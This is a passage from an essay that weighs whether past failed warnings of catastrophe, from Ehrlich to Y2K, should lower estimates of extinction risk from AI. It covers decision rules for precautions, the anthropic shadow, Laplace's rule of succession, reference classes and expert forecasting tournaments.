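Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on terrorism, and R. P. Eddy devoted half of *Warnings* (2017) to experts whom officials ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They named such people after Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The rest of the book considers people whose warnings might still come true, including Yudkowsky, who warns about AI.

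Clarke and Eddy propose assessing four things: the warning, the people who have to decide, the person who gives the warning, and the critics. In their account, a true Cassandra's warning often concerns something that has never happened before, or sounds outlandish. No single official is responsible for dealing with it. The Cassandra is usually a proven expert who reasons from data, questions what others assume and feels personally responsible for being heard. The critics may have careers or money at stake, or they may accept that there is a problem but say that now is not the time to address it.

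Much of this is good advice about why organisations miss things. It is weaker as a test of whether a warning is true, because Clarke and Eddy started with warnings that had come true. They would also have to check whether their signs appear in experts who were wrong, such as Ehrlich, a trained biologist who cited figures and felt responsible for the world. One of their own examples, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. Three years later she told American television viewers to expect 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by cities and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but no such wave of defaults followed.

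*The doomers were right* goes further and counts as successes some of the warnings that sceptics like to cite as failures. Besides television and the textile machines, the blogger algon33 mentions Socrates's complaint that writing would weaken people's memories, and conservatives' fear that making divorce easier would lead to more divorces. algon33 argues that in each case much of what people feared did happen, and later generations stopped minding because their values had changed. The essay adds that the changes were worth it overall, and that the doomsayers got many details wrong.

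The blogger titotal, who wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, replied with failed predictions, including the Rapture and mass death from Y2K, and objected to picking examples to support either side. Nearly all the essay's examples are social changes that some people disliked and others welcomed. A society that stops reciting long poems can later decide that it prefers books, but nobody would be left after human extinction to decide whether it had been worth it. The essay therefore helps to answer the claim that people who fear new technology are always wrong, but it provides no case of a correctly predicted end of the world.

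### When to act on a warning

Someone who has to decide whether to act needs more than the chance that the warning is true. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and completely prevents a loss of *L*. If *p* is the probability of the loss without the precaution, then doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when

*p > C ÷ L*

If a precaution costs 1 and the disaster it prevents would cost 50, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. A person who heeded a hundred such warnings would spend 100. If two of the warnings were true, that person would save 100 and break even. If three were true, the saving would be 150, so heeding all hundred would be worthwhile even though 97 were false. A long list of false alarms is therefore not a reason to reject precautions that cost this little compared with the disaster.

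The precaution available the night before the *Challenger* launch was to wait for warmer weather. The replacement shuttle cost about $1.7 billion. If waiting had cost $3.4 million (an invented figure), it would have been worthwhile if the risk of losing the shuttle was above 1 in 500, even without counting the astronauts' lives.

The rule assumes that the precaution works. If it prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, and does further harm *H* of its own, the condition becomes

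*p > (C + H) ÷ (e × L)*

With *C* at 1 and *L* at 50 as before, the threshold changes quickly:

| Share of the loss prevented | Threshold if the precaution does no harm | Threshold if it does harm worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | Never worth it | Never worth it |

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, similarly say that erring on the side of safety protects people only under certain assumptions. Two of these are that precautions don't take money from better uses and don't create significant new dangers.

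Hansen and Tickner give figures for applying the rule to swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Flu epidemics had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968, so a perfectly effective vaccination programme would have been worthwhile if the risk of an epidemic was at least about 2 to 3.5 per cent. If the programme had prevented only half the loss, the risk would have had to be at least about 4 to 7 per cent. A 1978 study of the decision found that the experts' private estimates had ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent, but nobody had asked for them.

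The epidemic never came. By mid-December, after 40 million people had received the vaccine, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government stopped the programme and faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, which probably cost it about another $100 million.

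Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even in hindsight. They add that the false alarm led to better disease surveillance and more research on the syndrome. That is true, but almost any large sum spent on public health would have bought something useful. A better criticism of Ford's advisers is that they had a cheaper choice. One of them had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Officials dismissed this during a coffee break because they feared distributing the vaccine would take too long. Stockpiling spends part of *C* now and defers the rest until there is better evidence, provided the evidence comes in time.

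For AI, people disagree about the value of every term in the formula. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance may still oppose a pause because other countries would ignore it, which makes *e* small, or because enforcing it would give governments dangerous powers, which makes *H* large. These objections don't depend on Ehrlich or *The Limits to Growth*, and they are harder to answer than a list of failed predictions.

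If *L* is large enough, though, the rule recommends protection against almost any threat someone describes, however unlikely. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after a hypothetical mugger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. One partial answer is that precautions also have a tiny chance of causing enormous harm, and the calculation has to include that too. The rule is most helpful when the probability is high enough for people to have some evidence about it.

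### When the cure does the harm

The worst harm from false alarms has fallen on people who had no say in the decision. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when India's government suspended civil liberties, officials had to meet sterilisation quotas, and police rounded men up for the operation. Doctors sterilised about 6 million men in a single year.

The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* traces India's sterilisation campaign to Ehrlich's suggestion that the country should sterilise all men with three or more children, but his book attributed that proposal to an Indian minister and complained that the United States hadn't pressed India to carry it out. He called this "coercion in a good cause" (jjmilt, *60 Minutes Guest Supported Forced Sterilization for Indians*). India had started its family-planning programme in 1952, long before Ehrlich's book,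 and the World Bank, a Swedish aid agency and a United Nations fund had lent it tens of millions of dollars. Ehrlich didn't cause the campaign, but he and many other respectable people made it easier to defend.

The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Paul Ehrlich* quotes a dialogue in which a character argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong "in expectation". If a population explosion really had been about to end the world, the character says, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to save it. The character is applying the decision rule with a huge *L* and ignoring *e* and *H*. Ehrlich expected famine within a decade or two, and a birth prevented in 1977 would have saved only a small child's food by the early 1980s. Force wasn't the only way to slow population growth, either. In the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read, the average had fallen to about two children per woman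 by around 1990, with far less coercion. India's sterilisation campaign also discredited family planning there and contributed to Indira Gandhi's defeat in the 1977 election.

China's one-child policy has a closer connection to *The Limits to Growth*. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), the missile scientist Song Jian encountered the Club of Rome's style of population modelling while visiting Europe in 1978. He already knew the mathematics of control from guiding rockets. He and his colleagues calculated that if Chinese women went on having three children each, the population would pass 4 billion by 2080, and that the country could best support about 650 to 700 million. They recommended one child per couple. Song's opponents, who wanted a gentler policy, had done their calculations by hand. In Greenhalgh's account, Song's computer projections impressed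 leaders who had little other social science to turn to after the Cultural Revolution.

Greenhalgh may give Song too much credit, since leaders were already encouraging couples to stop at one child in 1979, before his projections had circulated widely. In 2015 Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai pointed out that births per woman had fallen by more than half during the 1970s, under an earlier campaign that was also coercive. This makes the one-child policy look worse, because most of the fall came before it. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many under pressure from officials.

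The MIT team never proposed anything like this, and had conceded that nobody could simply order births to equal deaths. But their book treated the birth rate as a number to adjust and left others to work out how. The Chinese case supports Recht's complaint that using models leaves political questions to technical people. It is also a reason for those who want strict controls on AI to say in advance who would enforce them, and how people could end them if the danger proved imaginary. Limits on a few large companies would be much less cruel than forced sterilisation, but a permanent worldwide ban would need somebody with the power to enforce it.

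### Crying wolf

False alarms may also make people less likely to heed the next warning. In January 2017 British police tried to evacuate parts of the east coast of England before a storm surge that forecasters thought could kill people. The sea off Lincolnshire stayed 1.2 metres below the last great surge, in 2013. In *Friday 13th and the Long-Term Cost of False Alarms*, Muir-Wood (2017) worried about the lasting effects of the false alarm. The summary of Mazur's book says that false alarms damage regulators' credibility and leave them less able to deal with later risks.

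Tornadoes provide the best data, because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings and about three in four are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in places with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation above average. But ten years later JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that people didn't know their county's false-alarm rate, and that the rate didn't predict whether they took shelter.

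Both results may be right, since what people tell a survey can differ from what they do when the siren sounds. If Simmons and Sutter are right, a false alarm does harm that the decision rule leaves out unless one adds it to *H*. The amount of harm probably depends on whether people blame the same source for each false alarm. A household that has sheltered five times from tornadoes that never came has reason to trust its local forecasters less. Most people who warn about AI had nothing to do with *The Population Bomb*, but they lose some credibility whenever a sceptic brings it up.

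## Can survivors judge extinction warnings by past survival?

No list of past warnings contains a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Survivors can probably still use their own survival to judge such dangers. Some researchers have concluded that they can't, which would be a convenient answer to sceptics who cite a long record of failed doomsdays. But survival is evidence that the dangers people have already lived through were small, though it is very little evidence about a danger that nobody has faced before.

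### What survivors can't find

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, considered a catastrophe such as the eruption of a supervolcano. They supposed that it had a probability *P* of happening during some stretch of the past, and that humans would survive it with probability *Q*. People are alive today either because there was no eruption, which has a probability of 1 − *P*, or because there was one and they survived, which has a probability of *PQ*. Survivors should therefore expect to find an eruption in their past with probability

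*PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)*

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Someone who took the 9 per cent as the real chance of an eruption would understate it 5.5 times. The error grows quickly as the catastrophe gets deadlier:

| Chance that people survive the catastrophe | Chance that survivors find it in their past | How far this understates the real 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | Not at all |
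| 90% | 47% | 1.06 times |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 1% | 50 times |
| 0% | 0% | Without limit |

Ćirković and his colleagues used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that survivors can't observe. They concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone. They thought the problem affected estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, to the extent that scientists base those estimates on traces on Earth. It doesn't affect estimates of the risk of colliding with a black hole, which astronomers make by studying the rest of the galaxy.

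As a possible illustration, they plotted the known impact craters on Earth by size and age. Large craters are missing from the recent past, and the biggest exception is the crater from the impact 65 million years ago that many scientists think killed the dinosaurs. The plot is weak evidence because it would look much the same if large impacts were simply rare.

### Survival is evidence too

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the real rate would suggest. But he thinks the argument overlooks the fact that long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

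Suppose a planet has gone through eleven periods of equal length. Its inhabitants know that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and they find exactly one eruption in their past. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2.

| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody survives all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
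| The survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row, the anthropic shadow, favours the higher rate, but the first row outweighs it. Someone who ignored extinction and treated the eruptions like coin tosses would also get 72 to 1, because the chance of surviving one eruption is 10 per cent whichever rate is right and so doesn't affect the comparison.

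On this account, 5.5 is what someone who already knew the real rate should expect to find in the record. But people who know the record and want to estimate the rate have to reason in the other direction, and they should take the record roughly at face value. Thomas admits that he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and his colleagues were claiming.

The shadow seems plausible partly because of a misleading comparison with fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes will catch no small fish, so her catch is no evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones. In both cases she could never have caught a small fish, so she has to judge from everything she knows, not from that fact alone.

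Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, a human alive at the same time, knows the same facts about the Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

A defender of the shadow might reply that Jack's survival can't surprise him, since he could never have observed anything else. We can test this reply with Russian roulette. Suppose a player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 99 times in 100 and the other once in 100. The player survives the first shot and has to take a second. Keeping the same gun gives the player about a 49 per cent chance of surviving both shots, compared with about 1 per cent for switching. The choice matters because surviving the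 first shot is evidence that the player picked the safer gun.

### Which observers to count

The remaining disagreement is about how people should reason from the fact that they are one observer rather than another. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who ever live. The self-indication assumption widens the pool to all the observers who might have lived, which makes a world with more observers more probable from the start.

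These assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the "doomsday argument", which holds that humanity will probably die out fairly soon, since otherwise people alive today would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. The self-sampling assumption supports the argument. Under the self-indication assumption, a world with a long future was more likely to contain any given person, which cancels the argument.

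The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions differ much less about the anthropic shadow. Suppose the only inhabited planet has at most three generations of equal size, with one crisis before the second and another before the third. The chance that each crisis kills everyone is either 90 or 10 per cent, and at first both figures seem equally likely. Someone in the second generation has survived one crisis. Under the self-indication assumption, this person should think there is a 10 per cent probability that the risk is 90 per cent. Under the self-sampling assumption, that probability is 13 per cent, slightly higher because of the doomsday argument. If survival were no evidence, the probability would have stayed at 50 per cent.

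To keep it at 50, one has to assume that there are a great many inhabited planets, and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Some planets will then reach a second generation even if the risk is high, so finding oneself in a second generation is no surprise. The first assumption may well be true, but it is hard to justify so narrow a comparison, or even to say what "the same point" would mean for an alien species. The self-indication assumption would still favour the lower risk, because more planets would reach a second generation if the risk were lower.

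Thomas prefers not to rely on either assumption. In *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), he had already developed a version of the principle that people should usually match their beliefs to the chances they know, and used it to reject the doomsday argument. He expects other philosophers to dispute this, but it would be odd if people had to settle how many people the universe contains before they could judge a coin toss.

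*Anthropically blind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also recommends ordinary Bayesian reasoning. It discusses accidents at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people had suggested that if the machine kept breaking down, the reason might be that it would destroy the world whenever it worked, so observers would survive only where it had failed. According to the post, no number of accidents would be evidence for the anthropic shadow.

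### Late planets and old bones

Before Thomas's criticism, other researchers had tried to estimate extinction risks in ways that the shadow couldn't distort. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, were most concerned with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the light would arrive at the same time as the destruction.

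They reasoned that if vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached their part of the universe. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculated that observers would hardly ever live on such a late planet if these events happened more than about once in a billion years. They were 99.9 per cent confident in this limit.

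Within weeks, the physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that most catastrophes would destroy existing planets without preventing new ones from forming, so a planet's late formation would not be evidence against them. Two days later he withdrew the paper. In a version of their paper from the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's late formation as evidence only about vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming. For most other disasters they rely on old stars and on the planets from Mercury to Neptune, none of which has turned into a black hole.

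Their result mattered because physicists had defended particle accelerators by arguing that cosmic rays had produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) notes that an American accelerator had been running for five years on a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired a gap in this argument. They put the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion, assuming that nature produces such collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. If Thomas is right, the argument had no gap. He calculates that simply counting the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay gives a stricter limit than theirs. At 95 per cent confidence, his limit is one event in 4.5 billion years, while theirs is one in 2.5 billion.

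Fossils provide a simpler estimate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the yearly risk from all natural causes could be, given how long humans have lasted. If the risk is a constant *μ* a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

*e^(−μt)*

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore concludes that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. It also repeats the calculation for longer survival records.

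| Record of survival | Yearly risk is almost certainly below | Yearly risk is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues then asked whether the anthropic shadow could have distorted these limits. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, anyone able to study the question would find a long history behind them, however high the risk. The team tried four models of this delay. If science can arise early by luck, the few species that develop it in a very dangerous world will have done so quickly, before something killed them, and will find a history much shorter than 200,000 years behind them. In the simplest model of this kind,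 the shadow changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

The limits fail only if an early start is practically impossible, for example if science always takes about 200,000 years. The team thought this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The team also used evidence from other species, which doesn't depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical mammals die out at rates well below the limits. Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary, but it was so small that the two sides reach nearly the same numbers.

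### Why these limits don't cover new technology

Our 200,000-year record of survival applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it can't rule out much higher risks from nuclear weapons or climate change, and they advise caution about future technologies, including AI. They mention that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was, by his estimate, at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks.

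By the same formula, a short survival record proves little. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, and by the less strict of the two standards, those 81 years rule out only yearly extinction risks above about 1 in 35. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so *t* is zero and the formula gives a 100 per cent chance of having survived so far, whatever the risk. Humanity's long past is therefore no reassurance about a superintelligence, even if the anthropic shadow doesn't exist.

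### Which failed warnings the shadow could excuse

Malthus, Ehrlich and the MIT team predicted disasters that would have left many survivors. Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of deaths in a world of 3.5 billion people, and population in the MIT team's standard run falls without reaching zero. Someone would certainly have survived to count their warnings as correct, so *Q* is 1 and there is no shadow. Even if *Q* is taken as the chance that any particular person survived, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would lead the record to understate its probability by only about 6 per cent, so the shadow can't explain those failures.

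Few warnings concern disasters for which *Q* is close to zero. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to recover.

Nuclear war is an intermediate case. *Nuclear fine tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if there are many worlds, most observers will find themselves in one that has avoided a nuclear catastrophe, because more people are alive there. This is true, but the effect is modest unless the war kills nearly everyone. Suppose that a crisis like the one in 1962 has either a 50 or a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, and that both figures seem equally likely. When the crisis passes without a war, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability that the higher figure is right from 50 to 34 per cent. If a war would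 have killed 30 per cent of humanity, someone who fully accepted the anthropic shadow would lower it to 37 per cent. That person would stay at 50 per cent only if the war would have killed everyone.

Near misses also leave everyone alive, so survivors can count them without this bias. A long list of times when a war nearly started is evidence of danger, even though no war followed.

Anyone alive to count the correct warnings of total extinction will find none, so the count adds nothing to the fact that people are still here. What survivors can learn from that fact depends on how confident the warnings were. If twenty independent dangers had each had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been about one in a million, and survivors could safely conclude that such warnings were exaggerated. If each danger had a 10 per cent chance, people would survive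 all twenty about 12 per cent of the time. That outcome is unlikely, but not enough to discredit the forecasters.

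## How much should past failures lower an estimate of AI risk?

Past failures should matter a good deal to someone who knows nothing else about AI, and less to someone who has studied it. A sceptic who has found fifty failed warnings of doom and no true ones can estimate a probability of about 2 per cent that the next warning will be true. But that estimate depends on how the sceptic found the fifty, and on whether the warning about AI is similar enough to be counted with them.

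### Fifty failures and no successes

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a chance from a short record, the rule of succession. If *s* of *n* past cases came true, the chance that the next one will come true is

*(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

With fifty warnings and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next warning a 1/52 chance of being right, or about 2 per cent. The rule never gives zero, which would be far too confident after only fifty cases. It assumes that, before any cases are seen, every possible success rate is equally likely. Another common starting assumption halves the answer to about 1 per cent.

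The real rate could also be higher. If 6 per cent of such warnings were true, a run of fifty failures would still happen nearly one time in twenty. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 6 per cent.

| Failed warnings, with none true | Chance that the next is true | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% |
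| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

An estimate of 2 per cent is far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it may still justify a precaution that takes little money or effort.

The rule treats the fifty warnings as independent, but many of them aren't. Ehrlich and the MIT team both took up Malthus's fear, and other writers repeated them. If the fifty warnings came from five separate lines of thought, they should count as five, which raises the estimate to 14 per cent, with an upper bound of 45 per cent.

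The choice of cases matters even more. If whoever compiled the list was looking for failures and left out five true warnings, the rule gives 6/57, or about 11 per cent. Mazur studied 31 controversies and judged the warning valid in 18, which gives 19/33, or 58 per cent, although most of these warnings concerned much smaller dangers. No list could include a true warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

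### Four places to put AI

A reference class is a set of past cases to compare with a new one, and every new case belongs to many such sets. An insurer estimating the lifespan of a smoker who runs marathons gets one answer from the records of smokers and another from the records of marathon runners. AI is a much harder case because no set of past cases closely resembles it.

One possible reference class is apocalyptic prophecies. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky quotes a blogger called taw, who put the expectation of superhuman AI among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and said that none had ever come true. Just Tech cites a Wikipedia list with 200 failed dates for the apocalypse. Given that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next prophecy comes true at 0.5 per cent.

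Another reference class is forecasts from computer models. World3 has a poor record on dates, but climate models have a good record on warming. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming from 1970 onwards and found that 14 agreed with the temperatures that followed, after allowing for actual emissions. By Laplace's rule, the next such model has a 79 per cent chance of being about right. This class suits *AI 2027* better than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which doesn't use a model.

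AI is also a new technology, and no technology has yet killed everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 1,000 important inventions. The rule then gives 0.1 per cent. Even this class can support opposite expectations about AI's growth. Fisher and Severini describe how Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that the whole succession of technologies keeps accelerating. Someone will therefore expect a plateau or an explosion depending on whether they compare AI with single technologies or with the succession.

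Finally, one can compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species. About 100,000 years ago, at least four other kinds of human shared the planet with our ancestors: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two small-bodied species on islands in South-East Asia. All four are extinct, so the rule gives 5/6, or 83 per cent.

| Where one puts AI | Past cases | Laplace's rule | The chance of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
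| Apocalyptic prophecies | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% | The prophecy coming true |
| Computer-model forecasts | 14 of 17 were about right | 79% | The forecast being about right |
| New technologies | 0 of 1,000 killed everyone | 0.1% | AI killing everyone |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 4 of 4 rivals died out | 83% | Humanity dying out |

None of these comparisons is silly, but none fits well. The prophecies mostly came from scripture. The Neanderthals didn't design, train and test the humans who replaced them, and anthropologists still disagree about how much those humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Dogs, cattle and rats have flourished alongside humans, so counting all the animals that humans have met would give a much lower figure than 83 per cent.

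The LessWrong post *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes. When their estimates are averaged, the highest tends to dominate the result. Someone who gives the failed prophecies a weight of 90 per cent and the comparison with rival species 10 per cent ends up at about 9 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, a sceptic has to be about 99 per cent sure that the comparison with species is irrelevant, and no number of failed prophecies can establish that. The 9 per cent figure is also unreliable, because it depends almost entirely on four disputed extinctions.

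### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Psychologists have good evidence that people can predict better from past cases than from detailed plans. *Inside/Outside View*, a LessWrong wiki page, describes students who expected to finish their work well before a deadline but finished only one day early. When researchers asked the students how early they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day. Predicting from past cases is called taking the outside view, and predicting from the details of the present case is called taking the inside view. *Inside vs. outside view* traces the distinction to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

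Robin Hanson, Caplan's fellow economist at George Mason University, takes an outside view of all human history. By his figures, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each new way of living sped up growth by roughly 60 to 250 times. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes his guess that another such jump would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, which is closer to the "every few months or faster" he wrote in 2023.

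Unlike sceptics who call AI a passing fad, Hanson thinks it is the most likely cause of the next jump, but he doubts there will be a sudden catastrophe. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him pointing out that there is no precedent for one tiny part of the world "suddenly exterminating all the rest". He expects the next transition to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He also notes that people have panicked about automation roughly every thirty years since the 1930s and have been wrong each time.

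Hanson adds in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that most innovation has come in small steps, even in periods of rapid progress, and that most change has been peaceful and lawful for at least a century. He expects many organisations to supply competing AIs, with law and competition pushing all of them to behave well. According to AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him in 2019, he could change his view if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

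Hanson's history is weak evidence for anything as specific as a decade. It has only a few transitions, and a commenter on *The Weak Inside View* pointed out that one could add others, such as the evolution of multicellular life. The history is also less comforting than he suggests. Farming spread over much of the world, but most hunter-gatherers did not share in the growth, and farmers took their land.

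Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". If one AI suddenly takes over the world, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happens, to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He suspects that people choose whichever class supports what they already believe. In his view, past cases justify a prediction only when they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, which is true of students' homework but not of AI. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already told Hanson that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive.

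Hanson replied that he had never meant to end the discussion, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. An outside view uses simple features that have proved useful in many other cases, while an inside view uses concepts further from observation and longer chains of inference. He asked how well other people had done at predicting with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is a good question, because a long argument can go wrong at any step and still sound convincing.

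*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds with the example of a 100-megaton nuclear weapon accidentally dropped on New York. Nobody would consult the history of economic growth to find out whether it would wipe out humanity. One would first work out what the bomb does, and only then know whether any past trend was relevant. That is right, but physicists have equations and test results for bombs, and nobody has anything comparable for a superintelligence. The example therefore shows only that good direct knowledge is a better guide than a trend.

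Yudkowsky is right that no reference class fits AI closely enough to provide a precise base rate. But without a base rate, he also has less evidence for his own forecast. In 2010 he said he would rather use reasoning about causes to make "weak, vague predictions", but the prediction that everyone on Earth will die is much stronger than that.

The outside view is most useful against a known bias. *The Outside View isn't magic* observes that people usually improve an incomplete model as they gain experience, but that data alone rarely correct a systematic bias such as the students' optimism. If people who warn of doom always erred in the same direction, one could adjust for the error, but only after identifying it.

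Ehrlich and the MIT team mainly underestimated technology. Correcting for that mistake in AI forecasts means expecting more capable systems sooner, which is not reassuring, although it might also mean better safeguards. Resource forecasters can also start from an estimate of what is in the ground, even if it is a poor one, and shortages usually develop over years. AI forecasters have test scores but don't know what score would mean danger, and a new training method can change the systems within months. Another difference is that AI developers can decide not to build a system, while people in 1972 could not choose to go without food.

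### What forecasters concluded

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that helped others become more accurate. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent.

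Laplace's rule alone would give the experts' figure after about 30 failed warnings and no true ones, and the superforecasters' figure after about 260. The participants didn't calculate their answers this way, but the comparison shows how much confidence a number like 0.38 per cent implies.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study, published in 2024, with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Weeks of structured discussion moved neither group very far. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) came out of the study.

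Much of the disagreement was about which starting point to use. The sceptics began with how slowly the world usually changes and how rarely anything threatens everyone, while the concerned group began with the arrival of something more capable than people. These are two of the reference classes above, which may be why discussing the details further did so little to narrow the disagreement. The groups disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

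By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The organisers report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so.

| What AI achieved | Chance the experts gave it | Chance the superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
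| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

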